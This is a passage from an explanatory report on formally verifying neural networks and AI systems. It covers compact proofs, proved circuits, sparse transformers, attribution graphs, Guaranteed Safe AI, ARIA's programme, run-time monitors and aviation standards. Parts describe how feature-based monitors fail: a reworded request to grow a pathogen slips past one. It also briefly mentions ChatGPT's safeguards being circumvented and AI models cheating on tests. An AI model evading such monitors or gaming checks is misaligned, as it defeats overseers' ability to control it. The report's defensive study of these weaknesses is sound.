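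Better explanations also gave better guarantees for the same amount of work. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. The closer a model was to following that pattern alone, the higher the accuracy these strategies could guarantee.

These results are proofs that cover every possible input, so they are stronger than test scores. But even the 95.3% guarantee allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs, while the models actually fail on about 13,000. The network is also tiny, and its task has an exact specification. Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models with inputs of other lengths, but did not try larger architectures or less artificial tasks.

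### How small errors add up

The main obstacle is the part of a network that the explanation leaves out. In the attention scores, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring everything else causes only a small error. But the table of scores is a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

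Suppose 10,000 unexplained weights each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all point the same way, the total is 100, and a proof has to allow for that case unless it can rule it out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the effects cancel. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

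Later researchers have tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) builds proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. In principle, one procedure could then turn any model's crosscoder into a proof. The error limit grows from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

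K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a useful limit within a single layer but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the combined size of all the features' effects on a neuron. The researchers raised this share to 60% by penalising the other features during training, with almost no loss in how accurately the crosscoder described the activations. Raising it further made the description less accurate.

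*Interactions between crosscoder features* also cites work on networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In that work, a more detailed explanation again gave a tighter limit for the same length of proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by other methods. Compact proofs may be more useful for this than for certifying large models, since a poor guarantee shows how much an explanation leaves out.

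### Circuits with guarantees

Another approach is to prove that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is enough to reproduce the network's answers. To find a circuit, researchers remove components one at a time, usually by setting their outputs to zero or an average value, and keep only those that matter. They normally check the circuit on sample inputs.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace sampling with proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, much as a miter joins two digital circuits. The verifier α,β-CROWN must then prove that the full network's scores and the circuit's scores stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around chosen pictures. The table compares these circuits with ones found by sampling.

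| Pictures | Average parts in sampled circuit | Average parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

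Sampling took less than half a second, but most of the circuits it found disagreed with the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed only a few more parts.

Fixing the removed components at zero is also artificial, because they vary in the real network. Hadad and colleagues ran a second check that lets these components take any values that inputs in the region can produce. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by the usual methods passed. This check is closer to a hardware interface than the other methods here.

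Even a proved circuit may not be the only explanation. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines six signals with XOR to output the bit x₂. One signal is x₂ itself, two are x₁, two are x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. The first signal alone is a correct circuit. So is the pair x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which does not use the first signal. The first signal together with the two copies of x₁ is another correct circuit, because the copies cancel. Removing either copy alone breaks it, so a search that removes one part at a time would stop there, even though both copies could be removed together.

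The networks are small image classifiers, and the proofs cover only small regions around particular pictures. The proofs show which parts of a network are enough to produce an answer but not what each part does, so an engineer still has no specification to reuse for other inputs.

### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can also make parts easier to find by changing how they train the network. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

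Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well overall.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

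1. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten tokens, but only 0.02 in a text of 100. So Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Unlike the 6502 analyses, this explanation describes what the circuit computes and correctly predicts new errors.

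Gao and colleagues' work also shows that finding a part is not enough to verify it. It would be impossible to prove that their nested-list circuit closes every list correctly, because its method is wrong for long lists. The quotation circuit may be more reliable, but it uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues fixed the rest of the network at its average values, so they did not rule out that some input could disturb the circuit through the other 32. They acknowledge that this method is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

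A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Keeping a chip easy to check adds much less overhead, about 2% of the area in Testa and colleagues' designs. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect sparse training to produce models as capable as the leading ones.

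*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time and found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary models. But it too used small models, so it does not solve the scaling problem.

Gao and colleagues suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They train the sparse model to match the ordinary model layer by layer, using small translators that convert activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They propose training sparse models this way for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception,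 because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic study an ordinary language model by building an interpretable substitute for it. They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained versions with up to 30 million features.

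An attribution graph shows how the active features lead to the model's next token. In one example, the model has to complete an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt supplies the N. The graph contains features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which feed features for writing each word's first letter. Those first-letter features support a feature for writing "DAG".

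How much of the model such graphs explain depends on what counts as an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron layers of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Errors in one layer also carry over into later ones.

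To study a single prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed as fixed error terms and freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The substitute then matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, and partly because of the unexplained error terms. The full graph can have millions of connections. Keeping only the most important parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%, but the smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. It also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

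Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. The results generally, but not always, agreed with the graphs. This is good evidence about how the model handled a particular prompt, but a proof would need connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder's weights provide such connections, though the researchers found them harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with each other.

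### Proofs about interpretable substitutes

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such features are in five small language models. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst-affected layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of substitute. An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share only eight or nine of their 20 features. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.05 and 0.38.

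In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. An automatic monitor that relied on these features would have let the reworded request through. However, some of the instability comes from the language models themselves, since the one-word changes altered the underlying model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff also used neural-network verifiers to bound how far a substitute's output can differ from that of the layer it replaces. They take a sentence, construct a set of activations meant to cover its variations, and prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a certain amount anywhere in the set. For an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that one type of substitute typically stays within 1 of the original activations. The proven bounds were larger in later layers. The largest differences they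 could find by direct search also grew, so overestimation by the verifier does not explain the whole increase.

Retraining one substitute with verification in mind lowered the proved limit by about 90%. But only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 for every variation of a sentence.

These proofs treat each layer separately. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose giving each block of layers a range of permitted inputs, then proving that every output of one block lies within the next block's range. A proof would then connect the blocks, whereas Intel could check its assumptions about neighbouring clusters only by simulation. So far the ranges do not fit together. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified range is about five times too small to contain the previous block's possible outputs. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computing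 time, widening the ranges, or retraining the language model so that each block's outputs vary less.

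## Proposals for assuring whole systems that contain networks

Engineers can require a driverless car not to hit anyone, even though they cannot specify which pictures its camera network should label as pedestrians. The requirement concerns the positions and speeds of the car and the people around it, which have agreed meanings, unlike the network's weights. Several proposals therefore leave the network mostly unexplained and surround it with parts that engineers design, such as interfaces, monitors and backup systems.

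### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious version. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable.
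- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks related the networks' inputs to their outputs and used no world model. With a model of how aircraft move, engineers can state the requirement they care about, that the aircraft do not collide.

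The world model can over-approximate instead of predicting everything exactly. Where people are involved, it can list everything a person might do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. This can rule out all but very cautious systems. If the model allows for a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only if it drives very slowly past every pavement.

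The verifier can also check one output at a time. For example, an AI system might propose a plan and carry it out only after the verifier has proved it safe. Nobody then has to understand how the network produced the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, where the rules are far simpler than the skill of a good player. A world model may likewise be easier to write and inspect than an explanation of the network.

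### The case for guarantees

The strongest argument for this approach is that testing is inadequate when failures are very harmful and someone may be trying to cause them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

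Even their example slightly overstates what testing can achieve. They say that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives a limit of three failures per million miles. That limit holds only if traffic stays the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to driverless cars.

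### Objections to the world model

Critics mostly accept that proofs are valuable but doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough world model. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the real world may differ from it. For instance, engineers used formal tools on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered its digital logic, not the landing.

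Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that checks each DNA sequence a customer orders and verifies that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. This would require a model of what any sequence could do to a human body. Biological modeling was far from this in 2022, when a leading simulation of a living cell covered just 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens demands of this kind to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

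A DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a fixed list is much easier to verify. Matching a sequence against a list is an ordinary software task with an exact specification, so the proof needs no model of the body. But it does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

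(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof cannot establish the value of ε. Engineers could estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, but the guarantee would then depend on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on. They would need three million steps without a wrong prediction to be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million.

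They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because someone planning an attack can choose a plan whose main result is easy to predict and ignore its side effects, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful side effect.

Defenders' best reply is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so that other people can criticise, test and monitor them. They add that engineers would design new systems to be easy to verify, as chip designers do, rather than try to prove things about existing ones. These are good reasons to build explicit models, but they don't show that the models will be accurate enough for the hardest cases.

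Another objection is that a proof applies to a design, so someone must also check that the machine in use matches that design. Chip companies do this with a series of checks from the RTL to the finished silicon. A person using a chatbot over the internet has no such checks and cannot tell whether a certificate belongs to the model that is answering.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Showing this was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

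The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained why the agency had cancelled plans to fund a team to train specialised AI for this work. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

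Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

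ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that anyone tried to model the physical world and failed. But the new targets are much closer to what formal verification already does well, because programs and chip designs have exact meanings and engineers can often specify what they should do. One precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

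*Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Interest in the original goal continues, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, with world models and systems built from verified parts as examples.

### Contracts at the network's boundary

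For a system with a narrow job, engineers can get some of the same benefits without a detailed model of the world. They write a contract stating what the rest of the system needs from the network. They prove that the system is safe if the network satisfies the contract, and monitor whether it does while the system is running. Intel's engineers similarly turned their assumptions about neighbouring clusters into checkers, but those checkers ran only in simulation.

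Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this idea to an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from a camera picture, and an ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. Nobody can specify the right answer for every possible picture, so the researchers left the camera and the network out of the proof. They used an algorithm to work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produced them.

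In a simplified version, suppose the aircraft can be on the centre line or one or two steps to either side. A third step in either direction takes it off the taxiway. If the network reports that the aircraft is left of centre, the controller moves it one step right, and vice versa. The aircraft starts on the centre line, and the network keeps making the same mistake.

| Picture | Network's report | Controller's response | New position |
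|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left of centre | One step right | One step right of centre |
| 2 | Left of centre | One step right | Two steps right of centre |
| 3 | Left of centre | One step right | Off the taxiway |

The contract requires that reports of "left" never outnumber reports of "right" by three, or the reverse. It allows many mistakes, including the first two in the table, and forbids only those that would cause an accident. A monitor can enforce it by counting reports, without observing the taxiway, and can stop the aircraft before it makes the third move.

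A real aircraft also drifts, so the analysis must cover several possible positions after each move, which makes the contract stricter. If the drift is large enough, no contract on the reports alone can keep the aircraft safe, and the monitor needs another sensor.

This method gives Păsăreanu and colleagues a guarantee that doesn't depend on TaxiNet's size or weights, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof about the rest of the system. But the contract guarantees only safety, and the aircraft will stay stopped on the taxiway if the network constantly violates the contract.

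Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate probabilistic analysis to estimate how often failures would occur. They replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet confused one position with another on labelled pictures, then calculated the chance of an accident. They found that adding run-time checks based on the network's internal behaviour made the system safer. These probabilities are less certain than the contract because they hold only if the labelled pictures are typical of what the camera will see.

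### A simple fallback controller

When a monitor detects a problem, a backup has to take over and bring the system to a safe state. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off a car's controller while the car is moving. The backup should also be simple enough to verify.

Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

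speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20² ÷ 10 = 40 metres

The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. It lets the network continue only if the car could still stop in time after another tenth of a second, even if the network accelerates as hard as possible. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it could cover 2.0 metres in that time and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. So at the car's current speed, the monitor brakes unless the obstacle is at least about 43.2 metres away.

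The proof uses the invariant that the car can stop before the obstacle. If this is true at one check, it is still true at the next, whether the monitor has let the network drive or has braked. Therefore, no output from the network can cause a collision. The hybrid version of ACAS Xu works similarly, with the original table as its fallback.

The assumptions behind this proof matter more than the algebra. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop. The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from another camera network, the proof again depends on a learned component that nobody can fully specify. Engineers can reduce this problem with a simpler sensor such as radar, though it may have faults of its own.

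For a language model, the method works best where engineers can define the permitted actions exactly. They can verify that an AI agent's container blocks access to all but a few files and internet addresses, whatever the model outputs. But judging whether advice is harmful requires understanding it, so a monitor for harmful advice will probably be another language model.

### Lessons from critical systems

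Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI safety work with the way engineers develop systems such as aircraft flight controls. They describe an eight-step process and find that Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly covers three of the steps. The examples below apply the steps to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

| Step | Example | Explicit in Guaranteed Safe AI? |
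|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Taxiways, weather, camera faults | Yes |
| 2. State what the system must do | Follow the centre line | No |
| 3. Look for hazards | The aircraft leaves the taxiway | No |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause this | Yes |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | An emergency stop could block another aircraft | No |
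| 6. Specify how the system works | Roles of the camera, network, controller and brakes | No |
| 7. Build the system and verify it | Proofs, tests and monitors | Yes |
| 8. Argue that all this is enough | A written assurance case | No |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7, even though engineers rely mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and tests, and use very little formal proof. They trace all the failures to step 5 and the steps it depends on. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, most of the bugs that Intel's proofs should have caught came from faulty specifications.

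This record comes from conventional software, so it doesn't mean that verification would be easy for a network. Bloomfield and Rushby say that steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system based on machine learning, because engineers don't know in detail how it works. General-purpose models also make the first five steps hard, because the developer doesn't know what people will use them for.

Testing alone cannot fill this gap for the most critical systems. Aviation engineers may need a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend putting a thoroughly verified guard around a component that engineers cannot verify. The guard does not have to model the component. In a nuclear reactor, it can check a few temperatures, pressures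 and flows and shut the reactor down if any of them leaves its safe range.

Engineers can also add a second component that does the same job in a different way. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But if the second misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, perhaps because both work poorly in fog, they both miss one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence. They think a second component probably makes a system much safer, but that it is hard to say by how much.

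An assurance case brings these pieces together by stating a claim, such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway", and dividing it into smaller claims that each have evidence. A proof might support the claim that the controller is safe under the contract, while brake tests support the claim that the aircraft can stop in time. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to record specific doubts as well, such as whether a dirty lens could mislead both the network and its monitor. The developers must then answer each doubt or openly accept the remaining risk.

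Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments and found that most relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad behaviour), and on adjusting the model itself. They recommend that developers plan for recovery after a failure and work through representative uses in detail, not only the most catastrophic ones, because a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system. Following these recommendations would show which uses have an environment and specification clear enough for stronger methods, though it would not make a general-purpose model verifiable.

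### Aviation's standard for machine learning

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to turn such principles into a standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given to the US aviation regulator that August, set June 2026 as the target for publication.

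EUROCAE also planned companion reports to the main document, with those on human factors and information security due at the end of 2026 and one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) due in June 2027. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European regulator EASA is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view that safety depends on where and how people use a system. They note that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

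### What cheap proofs leave scarce

Proofs have been one of the most labor-intensive parts of this work. Intel's verification of one Core i7 cluster took about 20 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system. AI could reduce this effort, and ARIA is funding open-source tools meant to let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified programs and designs much faster than people can.

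Making proofs easy to produce would remove one of the main practical objections to formal verification. A team could repeat all its proofs after every change to a design, or try hundreds of possible contracts for a network. Dalrymple and colleagues had also hoped that developers could write safety specifications once and reuse them, so that verifying each new AI system would take little work.

A proof needs an agreed statement to prove, and engineers verifying a new system often have to write that statement first. Suppose proofs take 70% of a project's effort, and specifications, assumptions and tests take the other 30%. Even if the proofs took no effort, that 30% would remain.

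A small mistake in a specification can make a proof worthless. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. ARIA argues that AI models will find it harder to cheat on proofs than on tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of cheating that depends on untested cases, but a proof would not catch the program that returns an empty list, because it satisfies the faulty specification in every case.

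Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people need to understand and check. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two possible specifications require different results. Given the list 3, 1, 3, for example, one specification of sorting might require 1, 3, 3 and another 1, 3. Somebody who knows what the program is for still has to choose between them.

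If one AI system writes both the program and its specification, both may reflect the same misunderstanding, as the specification and the RTL did in one of the Core i7 bugs. When proofs are easy to produce, it is easy to show that a program matches its specification, so an independent specification becomes more valuable. Evidence about the physical world also remains hard to obtain, because engineers cannot calculate how well a car brakes on a wet road without measurements.
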